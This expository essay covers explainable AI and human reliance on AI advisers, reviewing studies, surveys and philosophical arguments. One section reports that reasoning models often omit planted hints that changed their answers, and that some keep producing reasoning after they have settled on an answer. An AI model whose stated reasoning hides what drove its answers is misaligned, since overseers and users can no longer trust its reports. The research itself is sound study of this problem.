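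Jocelyn Maclure instead defends human decisions by pointing to the institutions around them. A judge may be as opaque as anyone else, but she works under legal norms and other people check her work. Those checks help even if her stated reasons are not the real ones, because an appeal court can ask whether the stated reasons support the sentence. But a hospital or court can build similar checks around an algorithm, so this is a reason to supervise algorithms rather than to avoid using them.

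Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that in some kinds of situation algorithms should have to meet higher standards of transparency than people do. The case for this is simple when one program makes decisions on a large scale. If a recruiter has an odd prejudice, an applicant can try another company, but if fifty companies use the same program, a hidden flaw in it may shut her out of all of them.

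Algorithms are also easier to investigate in one respect. An engineer can run a program twice on files that differ only in the applicant's accent or sex, whereas a recruiter can't repeat an interview without remembering the first one. So a stricter standard for algorithms may be reasonable because it is easier to meet, provided it requires tests like this one. A standard that requires a complete account of the program's reasoning is harder to justify, because it could mean giving up more accurate advisers, a worry that London and Bonezzi and colleagues share.

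### Why explanations of black boxes are approximations

Most explanations of black boxes are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the decision. LIME, which is widely used, starts with one case, such as a patient a system has diagnosed with flu. It makes many altered copies of her record, perhaps removing the sneezing in one and adding fatigue in another, and runs the system on each. It then finds a simple weighted sum of symptoms that gives roughly the same answers as the system for patients like her. The explanation lists the symptoms with the largest weights, perhaps sneezing and headache.

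A simplified explanation of a system may describe a calculation the system never performed. Rudin points out that if an explanation matched a model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe this as a trade-off. The most faithful explanation of a neural network is a full description of it, which nobody could understand, and every simplification leaves something out.

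Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision, even when each is applied correctly. Suppose a bank's black box refuses anyone who has recently missed a payment or has spent less than a year in their job, and one applicant meets both conditions. If a method removes one fact at a time, neither will appear to matter, because the bank would still refuse her for the other. If it instead starts with a clean record and adds one fact at a time, each will appear decisive. SHAP, another popular method, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added, so it gives each half of the credit.

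If the bank instead refused only people with both problems, SHAP would again give each fact half the credit. The applicant has to fix both problems to get a loan under the first rule but only one under the second, and she cannot tell from the scores which rule applies.

In this example, we can settle the disagreement because we know the bank's rule. Schuster and Boge point out that with a real neural network, there is usually no known right answer to check an explanation against. They propose checking whether several methods agree, but add that all of them could agree and still be wrong. Each method should therefore first be shown to explain closely related cases consistently. This is a sensible minimum requirement, though a method can meet it and still be wrong.

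Peters is more optimistic because developers can combine several tests, such as removing a dark spot from a scan to see whether the diagnosis changes. These tests can show that a feature made a difference even if no one has a complete account of the network. In high-stakes cases, people can reasonably ask for evidence that an explanation has passed such tests.

### Testing a language model's written reasoning

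Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which raises the problem in a new form. The reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have found ways to test whether it is.

A common test of a model's stated reasons plants a hint in the question. Suppose a question describes a patient with failing kidneys and asks whether she should have a full or half dose of a drug. The model repeatedly answers "full". The researchers then add a line saying that a consultant favours half, and change nothing else. If the model now repeatedly answers "half", the consultant's opinion must have changed its answer. If its reasoning mentions only the patient's kidneys, the researchers count it as unfaithful, because it leaves out what changed the answer. They do this for many questions and calculate how often the model acknowledges the hint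 when the hint has changed its answer.

The stockings study had much the same design. In both cases, researchers change something that should not determine the choice, see whether the choice changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention what they changed. The results are not directly comparable, because a sentence about a consultant is much easier to notice than the order of stockings on a table, which makes a model's failure to mention that sentence more worrying.

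*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. Suppose a model recommends biopsies for 100 women, and an irrelevant note in the file caused 20 of those recommendations. If the model mentions the note in a quarter of those 20 cases, a doctor who reads its reasoning can catch 5 and will miss 15. If she rejects those 5, about 16% of the 95 recommendations she accepts will still depend on the note, compared with 20% if she had accepted all 100 without reading the reasoning.

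Models that reason at length seem to be more open than those that do not. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the researchers used only one kind of hint, which suggested the answer the user preferred. Which text people read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that words acknowledging the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A patient who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. However, the analysis counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without saying that it followed it.

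In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning off partway, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same dose after they change a step from "the kidneys are failing" to "the kidneys are healthy", the answer probably did not depend on that step. Work from 2026 that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* calls "Reasoning Theater" looked at models' internal activity instead, and found that some had settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning as if they had not.

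These findings don't show that written reasoning is worthless. *Lie to Me* notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so one rate cannot describe every use. The models in the 2025 study are also well behind current ones. Some evidence suggests that models can have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could, though predicting an answer is easier than identifying what caused it.

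The tests can show that a model left out a hint that researchers planted, but not what else it may have left out. For example, if a model's recommendations depend on a patient's spelling, researchers will find out only if somebody thinks to vary the spelling. A model that acknowledges every planted hint has passed a useful test, but its stated reasoning may still omit other influences.

### A false account and a sound justification

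In the kidney example, the model gave a false impression of what had changed its answer, but it might still have given an excellent justification. Suppose it wrote that the patient's blood test shows failing kidneys, and that the manufacturer recommends half the dose for such patients. Her doctor can look up the test result and the recommendation. If both are as the model described and nothing else in her file counts against half the dose, then half is the right dose, and the doctor can know this without knowing what caused the model's answer.

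The same goes for people. Peters describes a neuroradiologist who supports a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to protein deposits in part of a patient's brain scan. She may have actually made up her mind when she saw the patient's age. A colleague can still look at the scan, see whether the deposits are there and judge how strongly they support the diagnosis. The colleague can check this in the same way whether an honest person, a confused person or a machine pointed out the deposits.

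The doctor has to check more than whether the justification sounds right. If the consultant had wrongly favoured the full dose for a patient who needed half, the model might have written an equally fluent case for that. The case might have included the point that too little of the drug is dangerous, which could be true, and left out the blood test. So the doctor needs to look for facts the model omitted as well as confirm those it gave.

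Some reasons cannot be checked against a record. An experienced nurse may say that a patient should go to intensive care because he seems more confused than he did yesterday. A doctor who did not see him yesterday has to take her word for it, and so relies on her being honest and observant.

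## What explanations do to people's judgement and choices

A doctor may make better decisions after reading an adviser's reasons, even if she cannot tell whether the adviser actually based the advice on them. Researchers can test this by giving some people advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then counting correct decisions. In most of these experiments, the adviser is an AI. Explanations often make people more willing to follow the advice, but have seldom made people better at noticing when it is wrong.

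### Counting both kinds of mistake

Someone who receives advice can follow it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. An explanation may make one of these mistakes less common and the other more common, so researchers have to count both. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct. An explanation that only made people more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, would have appeared just as beneficial.

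Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way if the adviser is usually right. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and people follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. They make 66 correct decisions. If an explanation raises both percentages by ten points, they make 72, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Whether a study can detect reliance on advice also depends on when it asks people to decide. If a doctor already thinks a patient has pneumonia and the AI agrees, her final answer does not show whether she relied on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had people decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, so that researchers could see when it changed someone's mind. But 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so they provide little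 evidence about how specialists would use the same advice.

Fok and Weld object to judging people's reliance on an AI by how each case turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when she is unsure, and she has done nothing wrong if it then makes a mistake. They would call her reliance appropriate if she follows whichever she can expect to do better. That is the fairer way to judge one decision, but over hundreds of decisions, counting outcomes is still the best way to find out whether an explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong.

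### Experiments with older AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. On average, people with the AI's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

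The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair usually outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, which is about what people would get by following the AI in a random 78% of cases and their own judgement in the rest. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73% but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer to it.

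Seeing explanations made no significant difference to how well the human-AI pairs did. This result is an average over very different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few to check whether explanations helped with some kinds of AI and not others. The AI systems are also out of date, since the newest are from mid-2023. The findings about people may last longer. If they do, better AI will make the problem more common, because people will more often be the weaker partner.

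Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test with professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to HealthDay (2023), each clinician saw nine cases, including two without AI as a baseline. They judged 73% of those correctly.

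Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately trained others to be biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray, showing which areas had influenced the model most. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the model.

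| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and that difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians would have done much better by ignoring those models. The heatmaps showed what the models had actually used, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the main reason for the failure. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour's diagnosis that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the spine has to work out that the model is guessing from the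 patient's age, and she may instead assume that the AI has detected something she missed.

Specialists do not seem to gain much from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

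### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain in words what people would have to guess from a heatmap. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether such explanations help. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, to judge whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. All participants received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was correct for 75% of the cars according to three independent experts. Half of them also read the model's reasons.

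Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected barely changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%. People who saw explanations therefore made more correct decisions, mainly because they agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right. Using these rates in the formula for reasons as evidence, the advice people followed was right about 78% of the time with or without explanations, barely above the 75% for all the advice.

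Explanations may have improved judgement slightly, because people given them followed right advice 4.7 points more often and wrong advice only 2.3 points more often. But Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish that difference from chance. No group was as accurate as the AI. The most accurate group was right 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better to follow the AI on every car.

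Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two extra verdicts, one that the model had based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. These people followed right advice about five points more often and rejected wrong advice six points less often, but only when the two verdicts agreed. They took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had selected the cars so that it wasn't one. Outside the experiment, agreement between two assessments is often evidence that they are right, so relying on it may be more sensible than it looks here. It is riskier when both assessments come from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice.

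*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with source material. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. The main finding of one article, on the capercaillie (a large grouse) in Scotland, was that leaving carrion out for predators cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that the feeding raised breeding success by 35%. One group checked answers against the whole article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation.

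The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People given the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those given the whole article, but people given explanations caught fewer errors and trusted the AI too much. Preliminary evidence suggested that the problem was worse for complicated answers.

The result partly reflects the instructions. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the false ones, which makes it much like the rhetorician who can defend any decision, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model told to look for faults might have helped people more. But plenty of ordinary software prompts a model to explain an answer it has just given, which is closer to what Irons and colleagues did.

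### Explanations beside the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026), 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false, stated how certain it was, and was wrong about half of them. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. All participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on, and could then use the verdict or ask for more research.

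One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with only 31% certainty. Its explanation quoted a document that said the claim came from a distorted quotation, and that the original had added that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less. Participants could open the document and find the quoted sentence.

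They used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. So about two-thirds of the verdicts they used were right, compared with half of all the verdicts. They did much better than the used-car buyers, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Asking for more research was also an easier way to avoid using a verdict than having to choose the opposite answer.

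The explanations made no detectable difference to which verdicts people used. But 83% of those without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations may therefore have saved some reading without clearly reducing accuracy, which would be useful in a busy newsroom. Warren and colleagues cannot show how much the documents helped, because they gave no group the advice without the documents. Participants cited the evidence most often as a basis for their decisions.

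Where designers put the evidence seems to affect how often people check it. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In this study, the documents were a click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. People who reported more trust in the AI tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. These correlations are small and do not show which came first, but they fit the worry that trust leads people to stop checking.

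### When checking gets cheaper

Fok and Weld's theory, that explanations help people decide only by helping them verify the answer, accounts for much of this pattern. Their review lists 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in five of these the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the studies, so their sorting may fit the theory better than an independent reader's would.

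The same kind of explanation can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reviewer may still go on to call the film terrible. To check the classification, the reader has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to save her from doing.

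People also have to decide whether checking is worth the trouble. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, s the share of wrong answers that a check would catch, and L the cost of missing one. A check is worth making when:

Cost of checking < e × s × L

Suppose an AI summarises contracts for a lawyer and gets one in ten wrong, and each mistake she misses adds an hour to her work later. A check that catches 90% of mistakes saves her an average of 5.4 minutes per contract, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. Rereading each contract for 20 minutes would waste her time, but if the AI points to the relevant clause and she can check it in two minutes, she should. Now suppose the AI instead writes a fluent paragraph defending its summary, which takes her one minute to read but exposes only 10% of the mistakes. Reading it saves her an average of 36 seconds, which is less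 than the time it takes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)* reports a similar pattern with AI hints. Hints helped when checking them took less effort than doubting one's own first answer, such as when one narrowed a long text to a single idea that a person could test. Nearly right suggestions could also help, because people found them easy to correct. Hints failed when they took too much effort to check, or when an attractive wrong answer displaced careful thought. On questions about deception, people often noticed malicious intentions that the AI had missed.

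Many decisions involve choosing among several options, and reasons for only one of them may not be enough. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and an AI that names the nearest one. A drawing of the path to that exit shows that the path exists, but not that the other two exits are further away. They predict that people would benefit if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. A doctor choosing between pneumonia and heart failure has the same problem, because reasons to suspect pneumonia are of limited use until she has seen the case for heart failure.

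*Justified or Just Convincing? (2026)* proposes scoring language models on how well their justifications help people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It shows that adding suitable outside information to a justification can improve the score without retraining the model. This fits the experiments, since the capercaillie paragraphs and the windmill documents gave people something to check besides the model's argument.

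Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think harder, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites research in which it reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Both descriptions could fit if people rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. That result would be the opposite of the used-car study's, where explanations made people more willing to agree.

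### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can seem useful to people without improving their decisions. Warren and colleagues' participants rated explanations of the AI's verdict as more useful than a bare restatement of it (5.12 versus 4.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not use the verdicts any more wisely. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that merely believing an explanation was available raised people's sense of understanding how an algorithm works. A company could therefore make customers feel better informed by adding a button marked "Why this result?", even if hardly anyone pressed it.

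The same feeling can lead people to choose a worse adviser. Yeomans and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred human recommenders to a program that recommended jokes, because they felt they understood the humans better. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) summarises the study as showing that people who saw the program as opaque avoided relying on it even when they knew it was more accurate than humans. Part of this difference in understanding may be an illusion, since people tend to overrate how well they understand human decisions. A bad joke also does very little harm, so people could follow their preference at little risk.

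### What people choose when they cannot have both

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people from the United States and Britain. They first told participants to assume that an AI was accurate and asked how important it was that someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. Across 20 uses of AI, people rated explanations most important for reviewing parole and least important for organising pictures. They cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as a vaccine. The AI's accuracy had little effect on how important people found explanations, and they still rated them as more than moderately important when it was right 90% of the time.

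People's answers changed when they had to give up accuracy to get explanations. In two further studies, one with 112 people and one with 1,344, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they chose a point on the accurate side. They leaned further that way when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made people value explanations more. When a decision matters more, accuracy and explanations may both become more important, but the importance of accuracy may increase more.

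The slider is a crude measure, however. Nobody would want a completely inaccurate adviser, however well it explained itself, so one end of the scale was never a serious option. The position someone picks also doesn't measure how many percentage points of accuracy she would give up for an explanation. Hinton's question about the two surgeons is more precise in that respect, because it sets the loss at ten cures in every hundred patients.

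van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people far longer to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use they could vote for system A, which explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, system B, which gave partial explanations and matched the expert, or system C, which gave almost no explanation and was more accurate than the expert.

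| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with letting accurate systems make more decisions without human involvement. Yet nearly all the jurors voted for the black box in both medical cases. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls came up.

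Their reasons for wanting explanations elsewhere had little to do with whether to believe the system. They thought explanations would help people learn and improve their prospects, and help others find and correct bias. These are much the same as the refused borrower's interests in planning and appeal. A rejected job applicant can take another course, but a patient with a failing kidney can do little with an explanation of how the system matched donors.

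Thirty-six people are too few to establish what the public thinks, and the two juries did not always agree. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems. The organisers had also picked accuracy levels that made the choice clear, rather than levels that real systems had achieved.

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation to use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. One system was fully transparent and 75% accurate, another was partly transparent and 85% accurate, and the third was opaque and 95% accurate. People again favoured accuracy in medicine, where the odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.67 to 1.88 times higher than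 in the other three fields. If half would choose the more accurate of two systems for hiring, odds 1.88 times higher would mean that about 65% would choose it for medicine.

That is a much weaker pattern than the juries produced. Across all four fields, the average choice was almost exactly the middle system. The field, the wording and whether people had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the differences in people's choices. Personality seems to matter as well. With equally good information about the systems, people who were more inclined to trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, and those who liked exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

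### What a preference can justify

These preferences matter because people may ignore accurate advice from a system they find opaque, as Hatherley and colleagues argued about doctors. The jurors' votes suggest that patients may object less to black boxes in medicine than some doctors and ethicists expect.

But people's preference for explanations does not show that explanations make an adviser more trustworthy. Hunsicker and colleagues described the same performance to some people as an accuracy rate and to others as an error rate. The wording had no reliable effect on which system people chose, but those given the accuracy rate reported more trust. They had no more reason to trust the system, since one that is right 95 times in 100 is wrong 5 times in 100. If a change of wording can raise trust, so can an explanation that does not help people spot mistakes.

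The votes for accuracy do not settle the question against explanations either. A majority may be happy to do without reasons while a minority, such as people whom a court has wrongly rated as dangerous, has a good claim to them. Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation depends on an interest that is both weighty and widespread, and surveys are a reasonable way to find out how widespread it is. Twenty-six of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important to explain automated decisions in criminal justice, compared with 10 for stroke diagnosis.

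People's choices between explanation and accuracy also depend on whether they really have to give up one to get the other. Nussberger and colleagues recall a hospital controversy over Covid-19 vaccines, in which administrators got priority over frontline staff. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple set of rules that people had written. Staff who had agreed to do without an explanation for the sake of accuracy would have gained nothing by it.

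## When there is no record that covers the case

Anyone who gives up an explanation for the sake of accuracy relies on an accuracy figure, which helps her only if someone measured it on cases like hers. But her case may differ from the ones tested, the tests may have measured something other than what she needs to know, or nobody may know the right answers against which to score the adviser. The view that a proven record is enough assumes that none of these problems arises.

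Even deciding what counts as a case like hers is hard. Suppose a diagnostic program is right for 92% of women, 88% of people over 70 and 75% of people with asthma. A 74-year-old woman with asthma belongs to all three groups, and the testers may have seen only four patients like her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one person's probability from making predictions about many people at once, and argue that scale helps reduce the problem. A hospital with thousands of predictions can compare them with outcomes in many overlapping groups and correct the ones that don't fit, but a patient who has only the three percentages can't.

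### Cases unlike the tested ones

AI weather models show how hard it is to guess where a good track record stops applying. They learn from a few decades of weather, so they seemed likely to fail in a heatwave hotter than any in that period. *Beyond the record* (2026) contrasts them with physics-based models, whose equations describe how air moves and work the same way at record temperatures. An earlier global assessment concluded that AI models were structurally limited in predicting unprecedented conditions.

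That assessment used models that give a single forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing single forecasts is unfair when they aim at different quantities. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees, and the record is 42. A model that gives the average will forecast 41 and appear to miss the risk of a record, even if its underlying odds are exactly right. Wessel and colleagues instead compared AI models that give probabilities with a leading physics-based system that does the same. The AI models forecast record-breaking heat better in every region and at every lead time the researchers considered, and missed fewer records.

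Forecasters can build a track record even for unprecedented heat, by scoring models on days that were hotter than any before. Testers in other fields can similarly train a program on patients from nine hospitals and score it on patients from a tenth. But these tests cover only the kinds of novelty that testers think to include. A model that predicts record heat well might still fail after a huge volcanic eruption. Weather forecasts are also unusually easy to score, because the actual temperature is known by the next day.

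### A good score on the wrong question

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer.

The most accurate models were neural networks, which scored 0.86 on one set of patients. Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each of a patient's characteristics, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

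Another method produced rules that people could read. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. But asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for people who stay at home, and the project was meant to help decide who could stay at home.

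More test patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those with asthma would have gone to intensive care too. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die without it. A model that predicts 5% matches the data. If a hospital uses that model to send 1,000 asthma patients home, 250 will die instead of 50. A hospital using a model that predicted 25% would have kept them, but that model would have scored worse in the test.

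The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since they had learned from the same kind of data. They knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, and the networks had learned to send them home. The project used logistic regression instead. The regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

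Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a model that people can both read and edit. It has a graph for each of 46 features, such as age or temperature, and ten more for pairs of features. Each graph gives the patient a score, and the model adds the scores up:

Total score = baseline + scores for single features + scores for pairs of features

Chance of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−total score))

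Suppose a patient's total is −2.2 without the asthma graph, which means a 10% chance of death. The graph subtracts 0.3 because she has asthma, so her predicted risk falls to 7.6%. If a doctor redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.3 instead, the prediction rises to 13%.

The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. It rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer than others too, which nobody had noticed in the original study. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before changing anything. An odd graph for heart rate led them to find that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had recorded those as zero.

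The model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable methods in the comparison. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that it matched the best neural networks from the original project. This supports Rudin's claim that a readable model often loses no accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful measurements.

Caruana (2017) concluded in a talk that nobody should use a model on real patients until a human expert can understand and edit it, even if the model has learned from a million patients and scores 0.95 on test data.

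### Validating the exact decision

London denies that the pneumonia case shows a need for readable models. Whether the prediction about asthma is a mistake depends on what people use it for. Asthma patients were less likely to die, given the care hospitals normally provided. A hospital could therefore use the model to find patients who might need more than the usual care, but not to decide who can do without that care. The same is true for patients without asthma, because their outcomes also depended on treatments missing from the data. With full treatment data, even a simple program would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

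London recommends working out which decisions the data can support, validating the system for those decisions, and using it only for them. London also warns that readable models can lead people to mistake a pattern for a cause. A doctor who reads in such a model that chest pain lowers the risk of death still has to find out why.

London is right about what went wrong, but the researchers had a sensible goal and thousands of patients, and they noticed the problem from the asthma rule. To validate the exact decision, they would also have had to send patients home on the model's advice and count the deaths. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data. Researchers need some reason to think a model is safe before they start such a trial, and they can't get that reason from the trial itself.

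Doctors and hospitals can get some evidence without reading the model. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that regulators should not require explanations of medical black boxes, and suggested letting users see how a system's output changes when they vary the input. A doctor could have entered a pneumonia patient without asthma, then added asthma and watched the predicted risk fall. The model had 46 features, so she could have tried each one in an afternoon, though combinations would have taken longer. If the input were a scan made of a million pixels, she would have to guess what to change. A hospital could also run a model without showing its doctors the output, then look closely at every patient whom the doctors admitted but the model would have sent home.

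Babic, Gerke and colleagues also wanted more clinical trials showing how higher-risk systems perform when their intended users operate them. They noted that US regulators had cleared most medical AI devices by a route that usually requires no clinical trial, only evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. So London's standard is hard to meet in practice too, and a patient cannot assume that an approved system has met it.

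Repairing a model also introduces figures that the record can barely test. When a doctor redraws the asthma graph, she sets the new figure by her own judgement, and the data include few patients to check it against, because most of those with asthma went to intensive care. The repair is still sensible, because a patient who stays in hospital unnecessarily takes up a bed and may catch an infection, but one who goes home when she needed intensive care may die.

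### Choosing between experts without being one

The doctors in the pneumonia project knew enough medicine to see that the asthma rule was suspicious. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what people without such knowledge can do when two experts disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records.

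A novice who could check an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion would not need to trust the expert. She usually can't, because experts argue from claims that only other experts can check. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how a debate between two experts goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other has no answer to the rebuttals, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. They are weaker still as evidence about a language model, which can reply fluently to nearly any objection.

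Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that even the better sign helps little in a serious dispute. On climate change, for example, industry spokespeople prepare persuasive rebuttals and will seem more convincing than real experts who are not also skilled debaters.

Agreement among experts helps only if they would not all make the same mistake. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then hears it from an expert who is right 80% of the time. She should now be 80% confident. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, she should be 94% confident. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the novice should stay at 80%, and a hundred more experts who did the same would make no difference. In Goldman's terms, the second opinion adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with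 the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Credentials are a form of agreement too, since established experts award them to people whose methods and knowledge they approve of. Levy points out that both sides of a lasting dispute tend to have good credentials. A novice can sometimes discover bias more easily. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

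Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice cannot calculate whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Car owners can tell whether a repair worked without knowing how to do it. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for others, including people they have trained. Goldman admits that novices can seldom find the records they need, and that a juror has no chance to investigate two expert witnesses during a trial.

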